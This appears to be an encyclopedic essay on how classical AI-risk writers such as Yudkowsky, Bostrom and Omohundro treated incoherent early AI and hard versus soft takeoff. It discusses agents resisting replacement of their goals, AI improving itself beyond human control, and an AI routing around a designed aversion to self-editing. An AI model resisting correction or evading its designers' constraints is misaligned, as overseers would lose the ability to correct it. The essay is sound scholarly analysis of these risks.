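# How long classical AI-risk writers expected early AI systems to stay incoherent

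## What an incoherent early phase and a hard takeoff are

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have long argued that a machine far more intelligent than any person could end up deciding what happens to humanity. In the classical version of this argument, which took shape between the mid-1960s and the mid-2010s, they mostly described the machine as an agent whose actions all serve a consistent set of goals. They wrote less about a possible earlier phase, in which an AI system is already powerful but its choices still conflict with one another. That phase could last an afternoon or decades. Its length matters because such a system might cause more accidents than one with consistent goals, but might also be easier to catch and correct.

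Some classical writers did describe immature, inconsistent systems. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) accepted that a young AI need not be fully consistent. But these writers expected this stage to be short, because AI would improve itself very quickly, or unimportant, because any system able to threaten humanity would already have outgrown its inconsistencies.

Most of the classical argument comes from five people. The statistician I. J. Good proposed in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that machines would design better machines. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that the result would be a break in history beyond which existing models of the world fail. Yudkowsky wrote the 2001 text for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence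 Research Institute. In *Foresight Vision Talk* (2007), Steve Omohundro asked an audience to design the year 2030 on the assumption that self-improving AI and productive nanotechnology both existed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument most fully in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. They did not share one doctrine. Good's best-known passages concern speed and control, and don't discuss whether the machine's goals would be coherent, a question Yudkowsky covered at length.

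### Coherence and utility functions

Coherence is the degree to which a system's choices across situations fit one stable set of goals. Suppose a man pays his bank a small fee on Monday to move his money from a savings account to a current account, and pays again on Tuesday to move it back, though nothing in his circumstances has changed. His behaviour is incoherent because the two transfers work against each other. Either might look sensible alone, but together they leave him where he began, except that he has paid two fees.

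Economists and decision theorists make the idea exact with a utility function. It gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When an action's results are uncertain, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability, adds up the products, and takes the action with the highest total. A coin flip between outcomes worth 0 and 12 totals 6, so the agent picks it over a sure outcome worth 5. Yudkowsky diagrammed a similar choice, in which acting has a desirability of 23.75, not acting has 8.94, and the mind picks the higher. Yudkowsky added that the boxes in the diagram need not correspond to data structures inside the AI. An agent can behave as if it had a utility function without storing one.

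No such function fits the man with the two accounts. Let *s* be the value he places on having his money in savings, *c* the value he places on having it in the current account, and *f* the value of the fee. Monday's transfer makes sense only if *c* − *f* > *s*, and Tuesday's only if *s* − *f* > *c*. Adding the inequalities and cancelling gives −2*f* > 0, which is false for any fee.

A machine can fail in the same way. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that always chose the option that came first alphabetically. Its actions would tend to cancel out, since an option's spelling has nothing to do with its results.

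Coherence is different from intelligence. A thermostat that cools the house at 74 degrees and heats it at 72 steers steadily towards 73, though it has almost no intelligence. The systems at issue here are the reverse, performing brilliantly on each separate task but showing no consistent purpose across them. Coherence is also different from benevolence, since a system can consistently pursue a terrible goal.

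The definition needs a restriction, because an observer with enough freedom in describing goals can fit a utility function to any behaviour. For example, the man might value paying bank fees early in the week. Coherence is informative only when the goals are stable and simple enough for an observer to predict new choices from them.

### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is AI improving AI, with each gain making the next one easier to find. Good (1959) outlined the idea in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, writing that once people have built a good enough machine, they can use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" follows.

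Later writers usually quote the 1965 version, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people are and could design even better machines. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good expected this first machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess how its successors would work because machines would design them.

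The argument has a gap, because a machine can be a better designer than any human and still be unable to design anything better than itself, or only something slightly better. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) quotes the premise that would fill the gap, which the philosopher David Chalmers named the proportionality thesis: within some class of systems, an increase of δ in a designer's intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of what it can design.

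Whether the premise holds is a question of quantity, and Yudkowsky explained it with a nuclear pile, offered as an illustration and not as evidence. In a pile, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. The number *k* is the average count of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. Below one, the reaction dies away. Above one, it grows exponentially. Self-improvement could behave like either kind of pile:

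- In an "intelligence fizzle", returns are poor. If an amount of work *w* buys only log(*w*) of improvement, then reinvesting the gain gives log(*w* + log(*w*)), and further rounds add almost nothing.
- In an "intelligence combustion", returns sit just above break-even. AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, and no single system races ahead.
- In an "intelligence explosion", returns are far above break-even, and the first system to reach that point improves enormously in a short time.

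The speed depends on both the size of each gain and the time each round takes. Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago in 1942 had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because it relied on the small share of neutrons that are released late. Yudkowsky notes that if the promptly released neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

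This is why the classical writers stressed the speed of electronics. Bostrom pointed out that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. If all of a machine's thinking sped up that much, it could do a year of human thought in about half a minute. Experiments and factories would not speed up to match, so in Yudkowsky's explosion scenario the AI starts with improvements that need no new chip factory, such as rewriting its own software or buying or stealing time on existing servers. He calls a system a "seed AI" if its builders intend it to understand, modify and improve itself.

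### Hard and soft takeoff

"Takeoff" is the rise in AI capability that self-improvement would produce, and the argument over its speed grew largely out of Vinge's essay. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030 and to set off a runaway that might pass "in the blink of an eye". He imagines the researchers protesting that they had only been adjusting some parameters and that all their previous models were "catatonic". That picture leaves almost no room for a powerful but incoherent system, because the models do nothing of note before the runaway and events are beyond human control soon after it.

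In September 1998, members of the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology, argued over the claim for two weeks. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that faster processors meant faster progress. He argued that growth had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much effect on the pace of progress. Even if total computing power did set the pace, he thought the resulting doubling time might be about two years, perhaps too slow for Vinge's scenario. Hal Finney, another member, replied that computers might still be too small a part of the world's combined thinking power for the effect to show.

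Vinge answered that there might be no singularity (or none that anyone could recognise), a hard takeoff, or a soft takeoff. Vinge rated a very hard takeoff the most likely outcome, followed by no singularity because people never master the complexity of software. Vinge gave little argument for this ranking, and Hanson complained that Vinge would neither elaborate on such opinions nor defend them. The ranking is weak evidence about takeoff speed, though the vocabulary has lasted much better.

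Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, described a soft takeoff as one that takes years, with people possibly disagreeing about when it began or ended. A hard takeoff is over within days or so and has no obvious precursors. Vinge found reasons for hope in the soft version and compared the hard one to a natural disaster.

A hard takeoff usually means a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within hours, days or weeks. Alignment Forum's *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on a website for AI safety researchers, puts a soft takeoff at years or decades. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* began as an attempt to clear up confusion, after people who argued for "fast" or "slow" takeoff turned out to mean quite different things. Because writers draw the line in different places, the time limits each one sets matter more than the label.

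### The two thresholds

A fast climb in capability shortens every stage, including any in which systems are powerful and incoherent. How much it shortens that stage depends on where the stage begins and ends. The terms "strategic threshold", "coherence threshold" and "pre-coherent phase" help to identify those points in the older texts, which do not use the terms themselves.

The strategic threshold is the capability level at which an AI system can affect the fate of the world. Yudkowsky gave one example below this threshold and one above it. The lives of a few million drivers would depend on an AI that controls traffic, while an AI with its own advanced nanotechnology could affect billions of lives and humanity's entire future.

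Writers can set the threshold at very different points between those cases, and their choice affects what they find. The Alignment Forum entry ends a takeoff when an AI is capable enough to *control* the fate of civilisation, which is a stricter standard than affecting it. A system might help to start a war or a pandemic without being able to steer what follows. Control probably takes long plans whose steps do not undo each other, so a writer who sets the threshold there builds a good deal of coherence into the definition and will find few systems that are both incoherent and strategically important.

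The coherence threshold is the capability level at which a system's behaviour becomes coherent. There may be no such level, because coherence could rise gradually with no natural cut-off, or it could depend more on how engineers build a system than on how capable it is.

The pre-coherent phase is the time between crossing the strategic threshold and crossing the coherence threshold. Call the two capability levels *S* and *C*, and let *r* be the rate at which capability grows. If *C* is higher than *S* and the rate is constant, then

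length of the phase = (*C* − *S*) / *r*.

With a gap of ten units, a system that gains one unit a day spends ten days in the phase, and one that gains a unit a year spends ten years there. (If the rate varies, the length is the integral of 1/*r* from *S* to *C*.) If *C* is equal to or lower than *S*, the phase has no length. Capability has no agreed unit, so the formula cannot produce a date, but it shows that the phase can disappear in two ways.

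One is speed. If *r* is large enough, AI crosses the gap too quickly for anyone to make use of the interval. This requires the rapid growth to have started by the time AI can endanger the world. If a system becomes dangerous some time before it is good at AI research, development between those two points proceeds at the ordinary human pace, and that time counts towards the phase however fast later growth is. Speed also cannot end the phase if systems never become coherent, because there is then no upper threshold to reach.

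The other way is for coherence to come first. If systems already act on consistent goals by the time they can affect the fate of the world, they are never both that powerful and incoherent, however fast progress is. This claim needs a reason to think that capability brings coherence, and brings it early enough. A person could hold this view while rejecting the hard takeoff entirely. Someone who expects a hard takeoff could also still believe in a short but harmful pre-coherent phase, lasting perhaps a week.

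## What early writers said about immature AI systems

Yudkowsky described an early stage of inconsistent AI in 2001. The other classical writers mostly passed over it. Only an explicit statement would count as denying that such a stage could exist, since someone who wrote only about mature machines may just have been interested in something else. The nearest thing to a denial is Yudkowsky's own claim that one extreme form of incoherence could not last.

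### The young AI in *Creating Friendly AI*

Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI* to explain how programmers could build an AI that benefits people and does not harm them. He expected them to start with a weak seed AI whose good intentions would have to survive an enormous increase in ability, so he had to consider the AI's early stages as well as its later ones. He describes an "infant" AI that can blindly mutate bits of its own code and a "mature" seed AI that can run any machine instruction and change any byte of memory it can see.

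He wrote that a young AI "doesn't really need to be in complete harmony" with itself, because it is too young to see the disharmonies. A few inconsistencies introduced by accident are not a catastrophe, since the mature AI will correct them. But programmers cannot plant an inconsistency on purpose and expect it to persist.

An AI with two projects that undo each other will waste effort on both, even if it cannot see the conflict. But Yudkowsky seems to have been concerned with whether the design would hold together as the AI grew, and for that purpose it is enough if a better mind finds the conflict later.

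Yudkowsky qualified the passage immediately afterwards, noting that, technically, his remarks on harmony applied to subgoals and not to supergoals. A supergoal is a goal the AI pursues for its own sake, and a subgoal is one it pursues as a means to something else. Suppose an AI running a city's traffic has the supergoal of preventing accidents. One of its routines slows the cars near schools, and another sends extra cars down those same streets because they have become quiet. The routines conflict, but the AI can use its supergoal to decide which one to drop. Without a settled supergoal, it would have no way to choose.

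Yudkowsky wanted supergoals to be correctable too, so that the AI would end up with the right ones even if its programmers had made a mistake. But a supergoal can be mistaken without being inconsistent, and the young AI he describes is confused more about how to achieve its goals than about the goals themselves.

Yudkowsky distinguished between how desirable something is to an AI and how desirable the AI wants it to be. The two differ in a smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't. A young AI cannot have this kind of conflict because it has no opinion about its own wants. Yudkowsky thought that ordinary processing in an AI should never separate the two, and that a gap would indicate an error in the goal system. Only a philosophically sophisticated AI, asking deep questions about morality, could legitimately develop such a gap.

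He also thought young AIs would probably be less trustworthy than humans, because they would be new and untried and would lack the smoothness of human minds. He therefore saw a real need for safeguards, not just human paranoia. He expected a young Friendly AI to agree, because if it would judge another new AI to be untested and in need of safeguards, it should judge its own code the same way. In the short term, he thought, it would probably rely on the programmers for most of the thinking about how to be Friendly.

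### Errors the AI would outgrow

Yudkowsky's most detailed example of immature behaviour is a bad habit. For eight weeks a programmer asks the AI the time, always between 6:22 and 6:53 in the evening. One day the programmer asks at 7:13, and the AI answers "Six-thirteen PM". The minutes are right, but the AI has filled in the hour from habit. Yudkowsky picked an error that no human would make so that readers would not judge the AI by what they know of human habits.

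The example illustrates a larger worry. When an AI often does something because it serves a goal, it develops shortcuts for doing it, and eventually uses them where they no longer serve the goal. If the habit were gathering power rather than telling the time, it might override the AI's concern for people.

Yudkowsky gave several reasons not to be alarmed that an AI might keep using a shortcut after it stopped serving its purpose, such as answering "six" when asked the time at seven o'clock. The AI has a motive to prevent this error, because a wrong answer defeats the purpose of answering. It could record where each shortcut came from and cancel the shortcut when its purpose lapsed. It could also use its speed to check actions that would be reflexes in a person. Programmers would have warning, because many harmless slips would come before a catastrophic one.

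Yudkowsky added that the error grows less likely as intelligence rises, and is unlikely to be a problem in "any AI transhuman enough to pose a serious threat to humanity". If the strategic threshold is the point at which a superhuman AI could seriously threaten humanity, he expected this kind of incoherence to be mostly gone by then. He explained why the error would become less likely, but gave little reason to think it would be mostly gone by that point. In a footnote, he made an exception for habits in an AI's decisions about changing its own goal system. A lapse there could lead to a real catastrophe, so he wanted the AI always to verify such decisions consciously.

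Yudkowsky also wrote that a planted false belief might work in a young AI, but not in a Friendly AI of human or superhuman intelligence. If a programmer writes code that makes a young AI treat the sky as green and ignore any sensory data that contradicts this, the AI will believe that the sky is green, and will believe that it believes this. Once it can form philosophical beliefs about its own beliefs, it will notice the anomaly and correct it.

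That comparison is Yudkowsky's best indication of when an AI's youth ends, and it puts the end at or below roughly human ability. He didn't say how long that youth would last. The corrections come "eventually" or in due course, which could mean minutes or decades depending on how fast the AI develops. The clock and the green sky are thought experiments. Nobody in 2001 had a self-modifying AI of this kind to observe, so these cases are evidence only of what he expected.

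### Incoherence too deep to repair

Elsewhere in the same text, Yudkowsky was much harsher about inconsistency. If an AI that chose options in alphabetical order could also modify itself, he wrote, its behaviour "would rapidly tear the mind apart from the inside", unless it just produced a string of error messages and got stuck. He did not explain how, but the mechanism is easy to infer. A self-modifying AI's options include changes to its own code. If it also chooses those alphabetically, some will break parts it needs, and it will have no tendency to choose the changes that repair them.

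Yudkowsky imagined a similar collapse in an AI whose only goal can be achieved once and for all. After it succeeds, every action has a desirability of zero, so the AI has no basis for choosing between them. It might stop acting, pursue leftover subgoals, or act at random in what he called the motivational equivalent of an epileptic fit. He thought a seed AI in this state would soon destroy itself through random changes to its own code, unless it had advanced powers of self-repair, in which case "some sort of odd equilibrium" might develop. So Yudkowsky did once consider a sophisticated mind that keeps running without coherent goals, though he pictured it as one that used to have them.

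The lenient and harsh passages are consistent because they describe faults in different parts of an AI. An AI that says it is six o'clock when it is seven still has a working process for comparing actions with a goal, and it can use that process to find the fault. The alphabetical AI's fault is in the process it uses to choose. On this view, small inconsistencies are normal in an immature AI and disappear as it develops, while deep ones destroy or paralyse it, so a powerful system would not stay incoherent for long in either case.

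The argument about deep incoherence applies only to an AI that edits itself. An AI that people build and then run unchanged could choose badly for years without damaging its own code. The argument also leaves out intermediate degrees of incoherence. For example, an AI might have two well-developed supergoals that take turns controlling it, both of which require working machinery. It would behave incoherently, but it would keep itself in repair under either goal.

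Yudkowsky worried about systems that begin a rapid rise in intelligence too early. He was not sure that any amount of programming or training could give the initial system mental structures that would survive into superhuman intelligence if it were stupid enough. He also told designers not to rely on conveniences of immaturity, such as an AI lacking the skill to rewrite its goal system or resist modification by its programmers.

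### Stages of seed AI development

A year later Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, divided the growth of a seed AI into "epochs" along four tracks.

| What the track measures | Lowest epoch | Highest epoch listed |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of its own code | Rewrites code without changing the algorithm, as an optimising compiler does | Understands how its code produces intelligence, and can invent new processes that contribute to it |
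| Self-improvement | Applies fixed routines until it has used them up | Sometimes becomes smart enough to see new kinds of improvement |
| Share of the work | Adds nothing to what a programmer with a compiler can do | Makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, who are better at it or have more time |
| Overall intelligence | A tool whose behaviour programmers specify, or which learns in a single domain | Broadly human in character, but substantially inferior |

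Each epoch in Yudkowsky's scheme describes a level of ability, such as how well an AI understands a sorting routine, but not whether the AI's goals agree with one another. He therefore didn't address the coherence of early AI here, although he described immaturity in finer detail than he had in 2001. The list also stops short of human equivalence. Yudkowsky pointed out this omission himself, remarking that AI researchers generally treated the subject as taboo, and then discussed what might lie beyond.

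His picture of immature AI may explain why he did not discuss its coherence. He argued that evolution produced very complex brains first and added general intelligence last. A successful AI project, he thought, would probably start with primitive parts that its programmers had designed to work together, which might amount to a "complete but imbecilic mind", and build up from there. Such an early system would be weak but unified, whereas the pre-coherent phase requires a system with formidable abilities and no common purpose. He therefore had little reason to ask how long that phase would last.

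Yudkowsky expected that when the AI first became able to help with its own design, it would understand only small parts of itself and would improve them against simple, clear-cut measures that the programmers supplied. Parts tuned to separate measures can easily work against each other, as the departments of a company do when each has its own target, though Yudkowsky did not draw that conclusion.

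Near the end of the text, Yudkowsky said that AI below human level and AI above it were plausible as "self-consistent durable entities", but that human-equivalent AI was not. This claim is about abilities, though it is easy to misread as one about goals. He thought it unlikely that a machine so different from a brain would have the same balance of strengths as a person, or that its progress would stop at the human level.

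The remark is consistent with an AI staying *below* the human level for a long time. This fits his view that programmers do nearly all the work early in development, when nobody can rely on exponential growth from an unintelligent core. On this account, an AI could stay immature for years, provided it remained well short of human ability.

### Bostrom's less intelligent agents

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what it ultimately wants, which he called the orthogonality thesis. He qualified the thesis, which read literally gives even an unintelligent agent a definite final goal. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for very complex motivations. For an agent to "have" motivations at all, they may also need to be integrated with its decision-making processes, which takes processing power and perhaps intelligence.

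Bostrom's point about integration comes close to describing incoherence. Without integration, a system could store a goal, or state one on request, while something else determined what it did. Bostrom raised this possibility in one sentence, then said that such qualifications should not obscure the main idea.

In the rest of the paper, Bostrom discussed goals that are useful for almost any purpose, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. More intelligent agents are more likely to recognise that these goals are useful, so he focused mainly on a hypothetical superintelligence that reasons far better than any human. He passed over less capable agents openly, and his reason for doing so implies that his predictions are weaker for them.

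Bostrom did not think that intelligence must remove every inconsistency. He noted that human goals can conflict, and that some people might want to change theirs to reduce the conflict. He was more relaxed about inconsistent beliefs. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of no rain. A bookmaker sells it two tickets at 55 cents each, one paying a dollar if it rains and the other if it doesn't. Each ticket looks like a bargain to the agent, but together they cost $1.10 and pay $1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and use it to argue that beliefs should obey the rules of probability.

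Bostrom argued that an agent that does not expect to meet clever bookmakers, or that has a policy of not betting, loses little by keeping some incoherent beliefs and may save itself mental effort. He was writing about probabilities, and conflicting goals might harm an agent more. Even so, the passage is hard to reconcile with any claim that a highly intelligent agent must be coherent in every respect.

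Bostrom's later book, *Superintelligence* (2014), gives more attention to young agents. It has a chapter on how an AI could acquire the values its builders intend, and much of the difficulty is timing. An unintelligent agent might be unable to understand, or even represent, any humanly meaningful value, while a superintelligent one might resist attempts to change its motivations. *Superintelligence 20*, a discussion page for an online reading group on the book, suggests that builders could not simply wait to switch the AI on, because it may have to run for a while and learn about the world before it has the concepts it needs.

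Bostrom called one possible solution motivational scaffolding. The programmers give the seed AI simple interim goals that they can code, and replace them once the AI can grasp better ones. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that the AI would hold the interim goals as final goals and might therefore resist the replacement. Muehlhauser and Helm, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the general form of the proposal as programming the AI's goal system before the AI improves itself beyond human control.

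In the scaffolding proposal, the young agent's goals are temporary but definite. The danger is that it holds them too firmly, which is nearly the opposite of incoherence. Bostrom also considered an agent that picks up its values from experience, as humans appear to, and whose goals would therefore be less settled. He suggested that one reason humans don't try to switch this process off is that they are not well described as maximising a utility function. In the discussion on *Superintelligence 20*, one participant asked why an AI should fit that description so much better. One answer was that people have poor access to their final goals and cannot easily modify themselves, and that an AI which humans understood well enough to design might have fewer of these traits. This answer depends on the designers having that understanding.

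Bostrom used the framework of a utility-maximising agent to describe the task facing a seed AI's programmer. A programmer who wants the AI to promote happiness, for instance, has to find a utility function that captures happiness. Bostrom used this framework to set up the problem, without claiming that a real seed AI would have consistent goals from its first day. He was tentative even about advanced systems. In a passage about a distant economy of AIs, he wrote that "perhaps" a more advanced motivation system would contain an explicit utility function, or would use some other design with no exact counterpart to pleasure and pain. If so, simpler systems might work differently. He described immature agents in these passages but did not discuss the possibility that their goals would conflict.

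### Writers who started with the mature machine

Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a short paper for the Singularity Institute, that many AIs "will converge toward a tendency to maximize some goal", an idea they credited to Omohundro. The wording allows for an earlier, less consistent stage, since a system that converges on something need not start there, but they did not describe such a stage.

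They argued that most utility functions should be stable, provided that the AI correctly predicts the effects of modifying itself. Their example is Gandhi, who does not want to kill people and would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to. A young AI could easily fail to meet this condition. If it could not yet predict the effects of its own changes, it might make one that altered its goals, and Yudkowsky and colleagues thought an AI might have to make a million changes to its code one after another.

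Good, Vinge and Omohundro also did not discuss the immature stage. Good's ultraintelligent machine is mature by definition, and Vinge's "catatonic" models do too little to act inconsistently. Omohundro argued that certain drives would appear unless someone explicitly counteracted them, but Bostrom reported this as a claim about "all advanced AI systems", so it does not cover less advanced ones.

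## How self-improvement was supposed to remove inconsistency

Omohundro explained how an inconsistent system would become consistent, though he did not describe an immature stage. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, a lecture from September 2007, he argued that it makes little difference whether an AI starts out as a neural network, an evolutionary algorithm or a theorem prover. Once the system can change itself, it tries to get rid of its own irrationalities. In the end all such systems converge on one small class, the "rational economic" agents that maximise expected utility.

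### Repairing a circular preference

The economists who founded rational choice theory derived it from axioms, rules that a person must accept to count as rational. Omohundro thought it would be hard to show that an AI with a complicated history must obey any particular list of axioms, so he argued instead from the resources a system wastes. Everything a system does, including computing, uses space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work). He used "vulnerability" to mean anything that uses up those resources with no benefit from the system's own point of view.

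Omohundro's simplest example is a preference that runs in a circle. An agent prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, so it drives from one to the next and ends up where it began. He put no price on the trips, but suppose each costs $8 and the agent values each move at $10. Every trip then looks like a gain of $2, yet after three trips the agent is back in Palo Alto and $24 poorer. It can repeat the loop until its money runs out.

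Stopping this loop takes more steps than Omohundro listed. No single trip looks like a mistake, so the agent needs a record of the whole loop. It has to compare the start with the finish and prefer being in Palo Alto with $240 to being there with $216. It has to trace the loss to its preferences rather than to the price of petrol. Then it has to change a preference and check that the change does no harm elsewhere. An agent that fails at any of these steps keeps driving. Part of the agent also has to be consistent already, because if its preferences about money were just as circular, it could not recognise the loop as a loss.

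The pressure to stop the waste does not determine which preference the agent should reverse. If it reverses its preference for Palo Alto over Berkeley, Berkeley becomes its favourite city. If it reverses one of the other two, its favourite becomes San Francisco or Palo Alto, depending on which one. All three repairs save the same $24 a loop, so Omohundro's argument predicts that the agent will end up with consistent goals but not which ones.

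Omohundro thought two other kinds of vulnerability mattered more in practice. One arises in bets with known odds, such as roulette, and the other in choices where nobody knows the odds, such as betting on a horse race or choosing between two motorways at rush hour. In both, an inconsistent agent is open to a Dutch book like the pair of rain tickets. He cited a theorem that an agent with none of these vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent. The theorem does not show that self-improvement will bring any real system to that point, or when.

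### Why repair might take time

Evolution also removes irrational behaviour, but Omohundro thought self-improvement would do it more thoroughly. When Omohundro was younger, a male bird mistook its reflection in the bumper of his family's car for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. Evolution makes animals rational only in the situations that arise as they evolve, and birds had not evolved among shiny bumpers. If they had, males that ignored bumpers would have left more offspring. Omohundro expected a self-improving system to consider situations it had not yet met and remove the faults they would expose.

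Foresight gives a self-improving system a large advantage over a species that needs many generations to lose a bad habit. But the system has to search the enormous number of situations it might face for faults that have not yet harmed it. Evolution doesn't need this search because it acts on faults that have already done harm.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, added two conditions that affect how quickly a system would remove its inconsistencies. The first is that a system has an incentive to eliminate all its irrationalities only if this is "not too expensive in terms of resources". Suppose the circular trip tempts the agent once a year, and finding and testing a repair costs $1,000. The repair would take more than forty years to pay for itself, so a sensible agent might leave the fault alone.

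The second condition is caution. A system would benefit from more efficient algorithms for the rest of its existence, but a change that subtly altered its goals could make it act against its present ones for just as long. Omohundro therefore expected these systems to deliberate "quite carefully" and study their own workings in detail before modifying themselves. They would also have to work out what their goals were. He pointed out that builders may at first leave a system's goals implicit in an algorithm, and that the system would want to make them explicit before later versions of itself made further changes. If its goals were tangled, this could take longer than the rest of the preparation.

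### The ladder of architectures

In later work Omohundro tied rationality to computing power. The rational choice at each moment is the action with the highest expected utility over everything that might follow, and finding it takes an enormous amount of computation. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, estimated that a straightforward calculation takes roughly *N* × *S*^*N* × *A*^*N* steps, where *S* is the number of things the system might sense at each moment, *A* is the number of actions it can take, and *N* is the number of moments. If all three are ten, that comes to 10^21 steps, which would take a computer performing a billion steps a second more than 30,000 years. Adding an eleventh moment would multiply the work by 110.

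Real systems therefore have to approximate. Omohundro imagined a fully rational designer who must choose the best system that fits a limited budget of time and memory, and asked how the choice would change as the budget grew. Omohundro (2011), in *Minds making minds*, illustrated several of the answers with small puzzles:

- With almost no computing power, the best system always takes the same action. This is ideal in a world that is a straight line with food at the left end and electric shocks at the right, where the system should always move left.
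- With slightly more, it responds directly to what it senses. On a grid with food in the middle, it can move left whenever it senses that it is too far to the right.
- With more again, it learns. Faced with two levers that pay out at unknown rates, it tries both for a while and then pulls only the one that seems better.
- Higher up come systems that remember particular episodes, then systems that deliberate using models of the world, and then systems that reason about their own reasoning, for example by deciding which tasks to delegate.
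- Near the top are systems that model and redesign themselves, which Omohundro noted did not yet exist.
- At the top is full rationality, where a system has nothing left to improve.

Omohundro plotted these stages on a chart with utility and computing resources as its axes, and used the same axes again in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*. Neither axis is time. To forecast when a system would reach each stage, a reader would also have to estimate how quickly its computing resources grow, which is the disputed question of takeoff speed.

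The ladder also doesn't fit neatly with the idea that early AI systems are incoherent. The system that always moves left is perfectly consistent, and it is fully rational in its own small world. It would do badly only in a more complicated one. How rational a system is therefore depends on how well its computing power matches its task. An AI whose tasks got harder as fast as its computing power grew could climb the ladder for a long time without getting closer to full rationality on its current tasks.

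In the 2013 text, Omohundro came close to acknowledging an early phase. He wrote that weaker systems "may not initially be able to fully act on their motivations" but will be driven to gain resources and improve themselves until they can. He did not say how long that might take. A companion post, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), predicts that autonomous systems will "work rapidly" to make better use of their resources, but it also gives no timescale.

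He had also become more careful about the central claim. In 2007 he presented convergence on rational behaviour as the outcome for any system that improves itself. In the 2011 slides, he labelled as a "conjecture" the claim that self-improving minds converge on good approximations to the best rational mind for their resources.

### Yudkowsky's self-produced design

Yudkowsky had reached a similar conclusion in *Creating Friendly AI* by thinking about software design. Suppose a programmer gives a seed AI a faster way to sort lists. The AI wants to become more intelligent, so it would have invented the faster method itself if it had been clever enough. If somebody swaps in a slower method, the AI will switch back when it notices. If somebody also deletes its memory of the faster method, it will eventually find the fastest one it can. It will even rebuild a deleted sorting function from nothing,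 unless the deletion has crippled the AI. Yudkowsky called this self-production.

The same process works against features the AI would not have chosen. Yudkowsky held that a feature must serve one of the AI's subgoals to survive, and that any subgoal the AI could not have produced itself is unstable. A programmer can add something the AI is too young to justify, as long as the AI will be able to justify it later. But an addition that rests on a rationalisation the programmer does not really accept will last no longer than the planted belief that the sky is green. He therefore expected a mature AI to correct the disharmonies he tolerated in a young one.

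Omohundro's system looks for wasted resources, while Yudkowsky's tests each part of itself against its highest goals. Yudkowsky's test is broader, since it would catch a feature that wastes nothing but serves no purpose. It also depends more on the core of the goal system being sound. Yudkowsky conceded that some circularity may be unavoidable, because the whole goal system has to evaluate its own parts. He thought an AI with the right core could correct "any number of surface errors".

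Yudkowsky is as vague about speed as Omohundro. He writes that a disturbed design returns to normal "swiftly", but that the AI restores the faster sorting method only when it "gets around to noticing" the change. Later versions are no more precise. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, predicts that AIs will "eventually" be able to change themselves freely, perhaps by learning to edit their own networks or by designing a more comprehensible successor. It adds that people might not like the changes.

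Omohundro was less sure than Yudkowsky that a self-improving system would lose every irrational feature. In his 2008 talk he called it hopeless to try to stop such systems from improving themselves. If a designer made an AI feel sick at the thought of editing its own code, he said, it would build another program to do the editing. By 2011 he was proposing safety through "controlled irrationality", using mathematical proofs that a program would, for instance, improve itself only in specified ways. If that worked, some inconsistencies could last because people had protected them from self-improvement.

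### New faults against repairs

Both arguments give a direction of change but not a rate. They also say much more about how faults disappear than about how new ones arise. A toy model with invented numbers shows why this matters. Let *n* be the number of faults in a system, *m* the number of new faults that appear in each cycle of self-improvement, and *r* the rate at which the system repairs existing faults. (This *r* is different from the growth rate in the earlier formula for the length of the pre-coherent phase.) Then

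d*n*/d*t* = *m* − *rn*.

The system repairs more faults than it adds when it has many, and fewer when it has few, so the total settles at *n* = *m*/*r*, where *m* is the number of new faults per cycle and *r* is the fraction of existing faults repaired per cycle. With five new faults per cycle, the system ends up with 10 faults at a repair rate of 0.5 and 50 at a rate of 0.1.

Suppose that both systems start with 100 faults, and that a system counts as coherent once it has fewer than 20. The number of faults after *t* cycles is

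*n*(*t*) = *m*/*r* + (100 − *m*/*r*)e^(−*rt*).

The better repairer reaches 20 after about 4.4 cycles. The worse one never gets below 50, so its pre-coherent phase never ends, even though it repairs faults in every cycle.

A cycle might last an hour or a year, so 4.4 cycles could be an afternoon or more than four years. But a faster AI does not necessarily end up with fewer faults. If an advance doubles the rates at which the system gains and repairs faults, *m*/*r* stays the same, and the system reaches the same level of faults in half the time. A hard takeoff would therefore remove incoherence only if it sped up repair more than it sped up the arrival of new faults.

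Omohundro and Yudkowsky wrote as if *m* would be close to zero, in which case any positive repair rate eventually clears nearly all the faults. But new abilities might well bring new faults. Omohundro himself remarked in 2008 that a system's overall irrationality often comes from conflict between parts that are each rational. A system with 10 parts has 45 pairs that could conflict, and one with 20 parts has 190. If capability grows by adding parts, *m* could grow faster than capability.

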